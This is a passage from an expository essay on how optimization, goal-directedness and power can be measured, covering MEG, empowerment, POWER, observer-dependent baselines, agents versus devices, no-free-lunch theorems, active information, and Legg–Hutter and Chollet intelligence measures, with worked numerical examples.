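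Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A mouse that always goes left scores zero for cheese, which it finds only half the time, but 1 bit for being on the left. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for cheese, since the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the score in such cases, for anyone who wants to distinguish avoiding a goal from pursuing it.

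If the goal is unknown, MEG uses whichever utility function in a chosen class best predicts the system's behaviour. The class has to be limited, because a class with a separate utility function for every pattern of actions would predict any consistent behaviour perfectly.

The liver remains a problem for MEG. If the liver can either work or fail, the goal of a high bank balance perfectly predicts that it will work, so the liver scores 1 bit for that goal. It also scores 1 bit for the goal of keeping its owner alive. MEG shows that a goal fits the behaviour, but several goals may fit equally well.

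### What a system could do

A system may be able to make a large difference without actually making one. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures this ability as the capacity of the channel from a system's actions A to a later state S′:

Empowerment = the maximum of I(A;S′) over all ways of choosing actions.

A robot in a corridor with eight open doors has 3 bits of empowerment if it can reliably enter any room. With two doors it has 1 bit, or only 0.19 bits if its controls send it through the wrong door a quarter of the time. Empowerment doesn't depend on what the rooms contain, so eight identical prison cells give the robot the same 3 bits as eight different workshops.

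POWER, a measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues, includes the value of what a system can reach. It averages the best attainable result over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

Here V*_R(s) is the highest total reward that can be reached from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which no action can change. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose the robot stays in whichever room it enters, and each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With n rooms, POWER is n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two rooms and 0.89 for eight.

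These values depend on the assumed distribution of rewards. If one room always has a reward of 1, locking all the others doesn't reduce the robot's POWER. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) rejects POWER partly for this reason. He also rejects empowerment, because a difference in empowerment doesn't measure how much a particular person has lost by their own standards.

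Oberman studies an AI that can act only by giving advice. He measures its power by the largest change it could make to a person's default course of life. He compares two distributions, one with the AI's advice and one without, over the situations the person will be in and the actions they will take, with later times counting for less. The size of the change is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions.

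A driver might follow a navigation system at 30% of junctions and otherwise take the usual road. At a single junction, the system's power is 0.3 as long as it can recommend another road, even if it always recommends the usual one. Oberman measures the driver's power differently, by the result they can guarantee whatever the system recommends. If only the usual road leads home, the driver can guarantee a 70% chance of taking it.

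If one position offers every future that another does and more, any measure that never falls when options are added ranks it at least as high. Such measures can disagree only when each position has options the other lacks, as in Oberman's example of a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel.

### Shared credit and stalemates

Suppose two people each control one heating switch, and both switches are on. In one house the heating works only if both are on, and in the other either switch is enough. The table gives scores for one person, with the other's switch left on, and for the two people together. For POWER, the rewards for a warm and a cold house are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the house stays as it is after the choice.

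| Measure | Both needed: one person | Both needed: the pair | Either enough: one person | Either enough: the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of warmth if switched off | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Bits gained over a coin toss for each switch | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

When both switches are needed, removing one person at a time gives each of them full credit for the warm house. When either switch is enough, neither person gets any credit, even though the house would be cold if both were removed. MEG has the same problem, since it assigns each person 1 bit for warmth in the first case and 0 bits in the second.

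In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation so that the shares of credit add up to the total. The rule averages what each person adds on joining, over every possible order of joining. In both houses, each person gets half the credit. But the rule would also credit the liver with a share of its owner's income, along with the brain and the heart.

A similar question arises when one cause produces another. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* asks whether the Bible optimizes, since the world would be different without it, or whether the credit goes to the people who wrote it. A removal test gives both large scores, because removing either would change much of history. Scrambling gives a clearer answer, at least for the present, because a printed book can't respond to what its readers do.

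Two systems working against each other can have no combined effect even if each makes a large difference. Suppose a room would be 20 °C without any control, and two equally strong thermostats are set to 16 °C and 24 °C. The room stays at 20 °C. Removing either thermostat shifts the temperature by 4 °C, but removing both changes nothing. If the owner of one thermostat can still produce eight distinguishable temperatures by turning its dial, that owner has 3 bits of empowerment even while the room stays at 20 °C.

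If each thermostat removes 1% of its own measured error per step, Bostock's final measure gives each a score of about 1.04 nats after 100 steps, and the pair a score of 2.04. The scores would be the same if both thermostats were set to 20 °C. The measure depends on how strongly the thermostats resist a change in temperature, and two thermostats with different settings can hold a room very steady at a temperature that neither is set to.

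A sensible replacement for a system can become outdated. Someone who has used a navigation system for years may get lost without it on roads they once knew well. Oberman compares the driver with their original, unassisted self and acknowledges that this baseline ignores the loss of skill through disuse. Removing the system today would show how much the driver now depends on it, but measuring how much it has changed the driver's life would require a comparison with someone who never used it and still knows the way.

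## Does the amount of optimization depend on the observer?

Anyone scoring the navigation system has to choose which driver to compare its user with, and most measures of optimization require similar choices. If they can choose freely, the amount of optimization depends partly on who measures it.

### One taxi and three choices

Suppose a taxi driver takes passengers to an airport from any of 1,024 addresses in a town. Every trip passes 20 junctions with two exits each, so there are 2²⁰ possible routes from each address. These routes all end in different places, and only one ends at the airport. Each address has its own parking bay at the airport.

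An observer has to choose a target. A driver who turned at random would reach the airport about once in a million trips, so a trip that gets there scores 20 bits. If the driver gets lost and ends up at a gravel pit, an observer who declares the pit to be the target also scores the trip at 20 bits, because random turns would lead there just as rarely. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail compares this to the argument that any series of choices is optimal under some utility function. Dovetail doesn't consider the problem a serious threat, but expects a good definition to deal with it.

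Whether the taxi's trips converge, spread out or do neither also depends on the coarse-graining, meaning which states the observer merges. Suppose all the addresses are equally likely. If the observer distinguishes the addresses but treats the airport as one place, uncertainty about the taxi's position falls from 10 bits to zero. If the observer treats the town as one place but distinguishes the bays, the uncertainty rises from zero to 10 bits. If the observer distinguishes both, the uncertainty doesn't change.

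The 20 bits also depend on the baseline of random turns. If a newcomer who follows the road signs would arrive half the time, the same trip scores only 1 bit against that baseline. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses a competent baseline like this to explain why people are hard to impress. A solution that people find without noticeable effort seems probable to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. He thought this was one reason many people claimed AI had made no progress.

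### When a goal shortens the description

Yudkowsky accepts that the score is relative to a prior, his term for the baseline. He restricts the choice of target with a version of Occam's razor called minimum message length. Under this rule, an observer should posit an optimizer only if stating its goal and power shortens the total description of events.

Suppose two people have the same map of a town and know where each trip starts. Sending a record of 100 trips turn by turn takes 2,000 bits. If the driver always goes to the airport, the sender can state this once, in perhaps 50 bits, and the recipient can work out every turn from the map. If the driver wanders at random, naming the destination of each trip takes 20 bits and saves 20 bits of turns, so treating the destinations as goals doesn't shorten the record. A coin that always comes up heads doesn't count as having a goal either, because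 adding that heads is the coin's goal only lengthens the description.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) supports this approach by making compression the test of whether a pattern is real. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors takes fewer bits. Nine wrong dots, for example, take about 10 bits each to locate, or 90 in total. By this test, the bars are a real pattern whether or not anyone has noticed them.

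Recognizing what a system is doing can greatly reduce the computation needed to predict it. In Conway's Game of Life, a huge pattern of cells could work as a computer that plays chess against itself. Someone who recognized this could predict what happens next by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

But compression doesn't always single out one goal. Dennett imagines two people who predict a woman's behaviour using different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Both accounts can be compact and reliable in the long run, even if they disagree on crucial cases, because each person treats their own account's failures as noise. On his argument, the existence of a pattern is objective, but the choice between rival patterns is up to the observer, because no deeper fact would settle which account is right.

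### The observer who knows everything

Yudkowsky acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to people, because it could predict their brains like the moving parts of a machine. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that if learning how a system works makes its results less surprising, then nothing is an optimizer to someone who knows everything. He thought this was as odd as defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world.

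As with the room-tidying robot, the baseline describes a world without the optimizer, so knowing that the taxi will arrive doesn't lower its score. One reply added that a controlled experiment can replace the imagined world. An experimenter can set up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and record what happens.

This answers the claim that every score would be zero, but it raises another difficulty. An observer who knows everything also knows what would happen without the driver. If the taxi would stay where it is, the baseline probability of reaching the airport is zero and the score is infinite. If the taxi would get there anyway, the score is zero. A score between these extremes requires a range of cases, such as the 2²⁰ possible routes. The all-knowing observer can count these like anyone else and find that only one leads to the airport. The 20 bits therefore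 don't have to express anyone's ignorance, but they still depend on someone's choice of which cases to count.

Dennett gave a different answer to a similar objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Spanish article *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, he argued that an alien that could calculate every local chain of physical causes would still miss something real if it never attributed beliefs and goals to people. For example, it could calculate every turn of the taxi without noticing that trips from 1,024 addresses all end at the same airport.

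### Forgetting the agent

In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Demski questions how an observer constructs the baseline. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. If he puts the chance of arriving at 99% and uses his actual beliefs as the baseline, the friend scores only about 0.01 bits. To get a useful baseline, he has to imagine the friend turning at random, which means forgetting that the friend is an agent while keeping his other beliefs. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to determine what to forget. If so, the measure could only test things already suspected of being agents.

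A commenter replied that people easily find a baseline. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and sees rows of houses already had a baseline without builders. To judge a friend's competence, people can imagine what a typical person would do. Demski agreed that the baseline is often clear in practice, but doubted that anyone could define it in general without first detecting the agent. But the hill example shows that his objection is weaker for optimizers the observer hasn't yet suspected.

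Demski's own proposal uses the observer's actual beliefs. Roughly, Alice regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if she would copy his choice when pursuing that goal herself. A passenger who doesn't know the town would copy the taxi driver's turns, but a dispatcher who knows every road would overrule the driver's occasional mistakes, so the driver is an agent to the passenger but not to the dispatcher. A commenter objected that children are agents even though the commenter does everything more competently than they do. Demski replied that children often count as agents because they surprise him enough in pursuing their own goals. He would judge children or animals that don't from more limited perspectives, such as those of observers with less time or data. The verdict then depends on which perspectives someone includes.

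His proposal also doesn't yet provide an amount. Demski suggests ranking Carol above Bob if Alice would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice. A commenter found a case in which such rankings are inconsistent. Suppose Alice has to guess a hidden coin toss. Bob is right three times in four and Carol 99 times in 100, while Dan chooses 1 if Carol is wrong and 0 if she is right. Alice follows Carol over Bob. She also follows Bob over Dan, because she can't learn anything about the coin from Dan's choice unless she knows Carol's. But she doesn't always follow Carol over Dan, because she can tell from Dan's choice when Carol is wrong. Assigning each person a single number therefore can't reproduce these rankings.

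### Complexity without an observer

Several proposals try to remove the observer. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* hopes to define optimization as a reduction in a state's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of the state. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about either.

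This still requires choosing a programming language. A record's complexities in two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the difference is negligible for a record of a million taxi trips, but it could be far larger than the 20 bits for one trip.

The choice of what to describe is harder to avoid. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a program can calculate a closed system's earlier state from its later state, the laws and the time elapsed. The later state therefore can't be much simpler than the earlier one. To find a large reduction in complexity, we have to describe the ice and leave out the air it warmed as it froze, which is again a coarse-graining. Complexity also doesn't identify a target, since a taxi at the gravel pit may be as simple to describe as one at the airport.

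### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. One is that the system is a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and the other is that it is an agent, which usually takes the best available action for some goal. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities according to how well each explanation predicted what the system did.

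A falling stone is easier to predict as a device than as an agent, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even without searching ahead, and describing it as trying to win is simpler than listing its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it's too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

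The experimenters moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared explanations of its path that treated it as a device, which could respond only to its last move and the cell in front of it, with ones that treated it as an agent whose goal was one of the balloons. The table gives −ln of the probability of the triangle's path under each explanation, so a lower number means a better explanation.

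| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |
| Changed balloons midway, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
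| Changed balloons midway, if they can't | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |

The last two rows describe the same path. The odds are about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent if we assume agents can switch goals, but about a trillion to one that it is a device if we assume they can't. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such assumptions, and call it a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

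Longer observation doesn't always help distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose the devices include every computable rule, with shorter rules more probable. One such rule is a planner that takes a goal as input, so an observer can describe any agent as a device by adding the planner to the description. The agent explanation's advantage can then never exceed the planner's length in bits. Making slow programs less probable weakens this limit, but if agents' planning time isn't penalized too, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a larger penalty for complicated goals, which is another choice of prior. Even if everyone accepted the same prior, the method would only give the probability that a system is an agent, not how strongly it optimizes.

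### Physical states and experiments

Another proposal takes the baseline from a system's dynamics. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* suggests comparing one trajectory with the average over all possible trajectories, which avoids having to remove the agent. The commenter acknowledges that this average depends on how the trajectories are weighted, and concludes that optimization is meaningful only relative to some expectation.

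Classical mechanics suggests a natural weight, phase-space volume, which stays constant over time by Liouville's theorem. But by that measure, almost none of the possible arrangements of the taxi's atoms form a taxi. An intact taxi would therefore get an enormous score wherever it was, much like the bottle cap, and the driver's 20 bits would be negligible. Isolating the driver's contribution requires averaging only over trajectories in which the taxi stays intact, so someone still has to choose which trajectories to include.

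The results of experiments depend less on what the observer expects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition by Kenton and colleagues, under which an agent is a system that would behave differently if it knew its actions had different effects. Suppose the town rebuilds a junction so that a left turn leads where a right turn used to, and tells everyone. The taxi driver will start turning left there, while a machine that repeats a fixed series of turns won't. Even an all-knowing observer would get the same result. The test also excludes the gravel pit as a target, because a lost driver wouldn't change course to reach it.

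But this test shows only that a system adapts. To measure how much it adapts, someone has to choose and weight the changes, just as a measure of robustness requires weights for perturbations. The definition may also be too broad. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that gradient descent would count as an agent under a similar definition, and another thought this was far from the ordinary meaning of "agent".

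A result like the one for Kolmogorov complexity could settle the matter. A record's complexity in one programming language differs from its complexity in another by at most a fixed amount, however long the record is. A similar theorem for optimization would show that all baselines and coarse-grainings of some natural kind give nearly the same score. It couldn't include every baseline, because 100 successful taxi trips score 2,000 bits against random turns and 100 bits against the newcomer, and each further trip widens the gap by 19 bits. The theorem would therefore need an observer-independent reason to exclude at least one of these baselines. Answering Demski would also require a procedure that can pick out the driver from a physical description of the town without being told that there is one.

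## Can one system be powerful across all problems, and should cost count?

Each score so far is for a single problem. A taxi driver who reaches the airport scores 20 bits for the trip, but that score doesn't measure how well the driver would play chess. To call one system more powerful than another in general, we have to combine scores from many problems. We could average them, but every search method gets the same average if we weight all possible problems equally.

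### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied black-box search, in which an algorithm learns about a problem only by choosing points and observing their values. There are finitely many points and possible values, and each problem is a function f that assigns a value to every point. The algorithm chooses each point based on the points and values it has already seen, and never evaluates the same point twice.

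Let Y(f, m, a) be the sequence of values that algorithm a finds in its first m evaluations of f. A performance measure c turns this sequence into a number, such as the best value so far. As Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem, for any two algorithms a and b, any m, any performance measure c and any number k,

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))), where both sums run over all functions f.

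The symbol δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the functions on which an algorithm's performance is exactly k. Since the two counts are equal for every k, the algorithms' average performance is equal too.

There are only eight functions from three points, A, B and C, to the values 0 and 1, so we can check all of them. A fixed search always tries A, then B, then C. An adaptive search starts with B. If it finds a 1, it tries C and then A, and if it finds a 0, it tries A and then C.

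| Values at A, B, C | Fixed search finds | Adaptive search finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The fixed search finds a 1 faster than the adaptive search on two functions, and the adaptive search is faster on two others. Each search finds a 1 at the first evaluation for four functions, at the second for two and at the third for one.

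Any other performance measure would also give equal totals, because both columns of results contain each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. The same is true of every search that never repeats a point. Such a search always starts at the same point, and the values found so far determine each next point, so two different functions can't produce the same full sequence. The eight functions therefore produce all eight possible sequences, once each.

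The theorem even covers algorithms that seem designed to fail. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two algorithms for finding low values, one that moves downhill and one that moves uphill. Over all functions, the downhill algorithm's wins and losses against the uphill one are equal when each is weighted by its margin.

Yudkowsky noted in *Measuring Optimization Power* that disordered preferences have the same effect as a disordered world. Someone who ranks the addresses in a town in a random order can't use the appeal of one address to guess the appeal of the next, however orderly the town is.

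### Why real problems escape

In 2001, Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley found that all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that rearranging the values of any function in the set among the points always gives a function that is also in the set.

The three functions with a single 1 form a set that is closed under rearrangement. The set (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) is not closed, because rearranging the first function can give (1, 0, 0), which is not in the set. On this set, a search that starts at C always finds a 1 on its first evaluation, while one that checks A, B, and C in order needs two evaluations on average.

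In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint counted the sets of functions that are closed under permutation. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed, or about 6%. With eight points and two values, their formula gives a share of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. This count proves less than it seems to, because nobody draws real problems from a random set of functions, and an algorithm may have only a tiny advantage on a set that is almost closed.

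Their better argument is that in most real problems, neighbouring points have similar values. One step on a mountain path never changes the altitude by a kilometre. A set of landscapes with a limit on steepness can't be closed under permutation, because a rearrangement could put the highest point next to the lowest. Limiting the number of local minima (points lower than all their neighbours) has the same effect.

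*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) shows that the advantage of local search depends on how a problem's values are arranged. No local search can outperform blind search across all possible arrangements of any single problem's values. The route planner described earlier can handle many destinations, but it would lose its advantage if straight-line distance were unrelated to road distance.

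Later work has found other limits to the theorem. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that it fails when the points are real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that many practical algorithms return to points they have already evaluated, which also violates the theorem's conditions. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) claims that some groups of algorithms differ in efficiency even on sets closed under permutation. The theorem rules this out for algorithms that never revisit a point, so any such difference must come from violating its assumptions.

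Even when the theorem doesn't apply, we may not know which algorithm to use. Suppose we know that the values either never decrease or never increase from A to C, but not which. The possible functions with at least one 1 are the three from the unclosed set plus 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0. Searching from A to C takes eight evaluations in total to find a 1 in each of these five functions. Searching from C to A also takes eight, so knowing this structure gives us no reason to prefer either search. Wolpert and Macready therefore argue that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the problems it faces.

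Past results don't remove the need for assumptions either. Wolpert imagines two scientists who test the same learning algorithms on held-back data. One adopts the algorithm that did best, and the other adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists predict new cases equally well. Hardly anyone would copy the second scientist, but Wolpert notes that nobody has written down the assumption about the world that justifies the first scientist's choice.

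### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, proposed measuring in bits how much better a search does than blind search. If blind search finds the target with probability p and the search in question finds it with probability q, the active information is

I₊ = log₂(q/p).

Active information is the difference between the "endogenous information", −log₂ p, which reflects the difficulty of the problem, and the "exogenous information", −log₂ q, which reflects the difficulty that remains. Erik (2007) discussed the three terms in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, when they appeared in a draft.

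Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes and a person may open only one. A clue names the right box half the time and a random wrong box otherwise. Following the clue raises the chance of success from 1/1,024 to 1/2, which is 9 bits of active information. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) interprets this as a smaller search space, since the person does as well as someone choosing blindly between two boxes.

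Active information equals Yudkowsky's optimization power when success is certain, in which case both would be 10 bits here, but the two can differ when success is uncertain. If only finding the prize matters, Yudkowsky's measure gives 10 bits for each success and 0 for each failure, so a person who follows the clue averages 5 bits. Active information also gives blind search a score of zero and anything worse a negative score, so luck doesn't raise the score.

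Despite its name, active information doesn't measure how much information a search uses. The clue produces 9 bits of active information but shares only about 4 bits of mutual information with the prize's location.

Highly successful strategies are rare if we treat all strategies as equally likely. According to *The Famine of Forte*, at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of strategies gain b bits or more, because the average of q over all strategies is p, the success probability of blind search. For example, if more than one strategy in 1,024 gained at least 10 bits, and so succeeded at least 1,024 times as often as blind search, the average would be higher than p.

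The controversy began with the conclusions people drew from this. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) ask where the assistance that makes a search successful comes from. Evolution News & Views, a blog of the pro-intelligent-design Discovery Institute, presented the earlier paper as a challenge to the ability of Darwinian processes to create new functional genetic information (*New Peer-Reviewed Scientific Article From William Dembski and Robert Marks*, 2009).

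That conclusion doesn't follow from the mathematics. Suppose a valley has 1,024 positions where a ball could rest, and the ball always rolls to the lowest one. Its active information is 10 bits, all from gravity and the shape of the ground. The bound of 2⁻ᵇ applies to strategies drawn evenly from all mathematical possibilities, but ordinary physical laws favour some strategies over others.

*Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), by the population geneticist Joe Felsenstein and Tom English, replies to later work by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert. It focuses on fitness surfaces, which describe how reproductive success varies between genotypes. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) also calls Dembski's argument from conservation of information invalid, though it concerns an earlier measure of his. Active information can still be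 used to measure success relative to a blind baseline.

### Which problems should count most?

A general measure has to give some problems more weight than others. One natural choice is to favour simple problems, since the world seems to follow fairly simple laws. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) give each function f a probability proportional to 2 to the power of −K(f), where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes f, so each additional bit halves the probability.

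With enough points, some algorithms then do better than others. For example, a function might be 1 at one of a million points and 0 everywhere else. A very short program can describe the function if the 1 is at the first point, but for a typical point the program needs about 20 bits just to give the position. So it makes sense to try the first point early.

But the advantage is limited, because functions with a single 1 are simple to describe but hard to search. Each 0 that a search finds rules out only one point. If all positions are equally likely, a search of N points takes (N + 1)/2 evaluations on average, whatever order it checks them in. If these needle-in-a-haystack functions make up 1% of the total probability, spread evenly over the positions, finding the maximum takes an average of at least 5,000 evaluations with a million points and 5 million with a billion. Everitt and colleagues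 prove that under their distribution the average must grow in proportion to the number of points. The proportion may be extremely small, so they consider the result mainly of theoretical importance.

The evidence for a shared structure is better in supervised learning, where the task is to predict labels for new examples rather than to find a maximum. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that real datasets are far easier to compress than random ones. They also turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks still learned to predict the labels, although the images had no meaningful spatial structure. Randomly initialized language models also tended to generate simple sequences.

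These results help explain how one learning method can succeed in many fields, but they don't show that simple problems are easy to search. Wolpert objects that people who use simplicity to try to refute the theorem are just assuming a particular prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) likewise notes that useful inference needs unequal probabilities, and that no-free-lunch theory gives no guidance on which to choose.

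Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) made simplicity the basis of a general measure. It scores an agent π in every computable environment μ, where the agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in the environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An agent can do badly in some environments and still get a high score if it does well in enough of the simple ones.

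Like any Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ) depends on the reference machine (roughly, the programming language). Suppose there are only three environments, and a specialist does well in one while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 10 bits | 0.9 | 0.5 |
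| Second | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 10 bits | 3 bits | 0 | 0.5 |

The specialist scores 0.113 on machine 1 but only 0.0009 on machine 2, while the generalist scores 0.079 on both.

The choice of reference machine matters little for one long record, but in Legg and Hutter's formula a difference of 7 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 128. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable policy there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. This seems to rule out treating Υ as an observer-independent quantity. Someone can still use the formula to state clearly which problems they care about, provided they also specify the machine.

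### Exhaustive search

The formula also leaves out how much computation an agent uses. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI gets the highest possible score but would need unlimited computation. Yudkowsky's measure has the same problem. One critic pointed out that exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best, always gets the maximum score.

Another commenter, who was still undecided about the measure, replied that exhaustive search wins only if it has enough time. For example, a computer that tests a billion 64-bit keys per second needs about 585 years to test them all, so it probably won't find the right key within a year. But a deadline only excludes methods that miss it, so a search that finishes in one second gets the same score as one that takes eleven months.

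Suppose two searchers look for the best of 1,024 designs. The exhaustive searcher tests them all and finds the best one. The guided searcher tests 16, using each result to choose the next design, and finds the fourth-best. The table also includes someone who picks one design at random.

| | Exhaustive | Guided | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 1,024 | 16 | 1 |
| Optimization power, in bits | 10 | 8 | 1.44 on average |
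| Bits per test | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| Bits above blind search with as many tests | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Time, if each choice takes the guided searcher a minute and the others 0.01 seconds | 10 seconds | 16 minutes | 0.01 seconds |

The exhaustive searcher scores higher on outcomes alone, but the guided searcher ranks higher once we count tests. Dividing the score by the number of tests penalises testing too heavily, because it ranks the random pick first. Each doubling of the tests adds only about one bit to the score of blind search, so the ratio always favours stopping early.

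We can avoid this by subtracting what blind search would achieve with the same number of tests. Wolpert and Macready similarly suggest using random search on the same problem as a benchmark. By this standard, the exhaustive searcher and the random pick both score zero, which seems right because neither uses anything it learns.

Counting time instead of tests reverses the ranking again. The exhaustive searcher finds a better design in about a hundredth of the guided searcher's time. With 1,024 machines, it could run all its tests at once, while the guided searcher would still have to wait for each result before choosing the next design. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure ignores both the number of trials and how many of them must run one after another. The guided searcher reduces the total number of trials, but not the number that must run in sequence.

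Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations and explicitly leave out running time. Their theorem therefore allows one algorithm to be much faster than another on every problem, as long as the two need the same number of evaluations on average.

### Intelligence, wealth and efficiency

Yudkowsky left resource use out of optimization power but included it in intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He proposed dividing optimization power by the resources a system uses or by the amount of optimization that went into making it, in an October 2008 post of that name summarized in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. A later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly distinguishes power, which other people can observe without knowing how a mind works, from effort, which depends on the mind's internal search process.

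One commenter asked how Yudkowsky's definition distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals in many domains. Another answered that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, since they can buy a phone designed by skilled engineers instead of designing one.

Dividing by resources helps here. If one person gets a house built for $200,000 and another pays $2 million for an identical one, the first did ten times as much per dollar. But we have to decide whose work to count. The first person may have found a brilliant architect who charged very little, in which case much of the optimization was the architect's. Money is also partly the result of earlier optimization, so if we count all of it as a cost, we penalize people who became rich through skill.

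What counts as a resource also depends on the goal. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's follow-up, argued that something is a resource only if spending it on one goal means giving up another. If so, dividing by resources makes sense for intermediate goals but not for a system's ultimate goal. A person who cares only about winning one chess match has no reason to save preparation time, but an observer with other uses for that time may still want to know how much the person spent.

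In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet chose different costs. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. His full formula weights tasks and possible courses of training. For a given level of skill at one task, its core is

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

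Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives during training. All three are relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. A system that needs 0.4 units of experience scores 1, and one that needs 0.9 scores 0.5. Memorizing the answers scores zero, because the generalization difficulty is zero when the training examples contain the whole solution.

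Chollet wanted a measure that developers couldn't raise just by giving a system unlimited data or built-in knowledge. He also restricted it to a chosen scope of tasks, so it doesn't have to average over every possible problem. But his formula doesn't penalize computation, so a system could get by with less experience by processing a few examples for a very long time. He listed computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency one could measure. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, his depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

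### Scores and costs in practice

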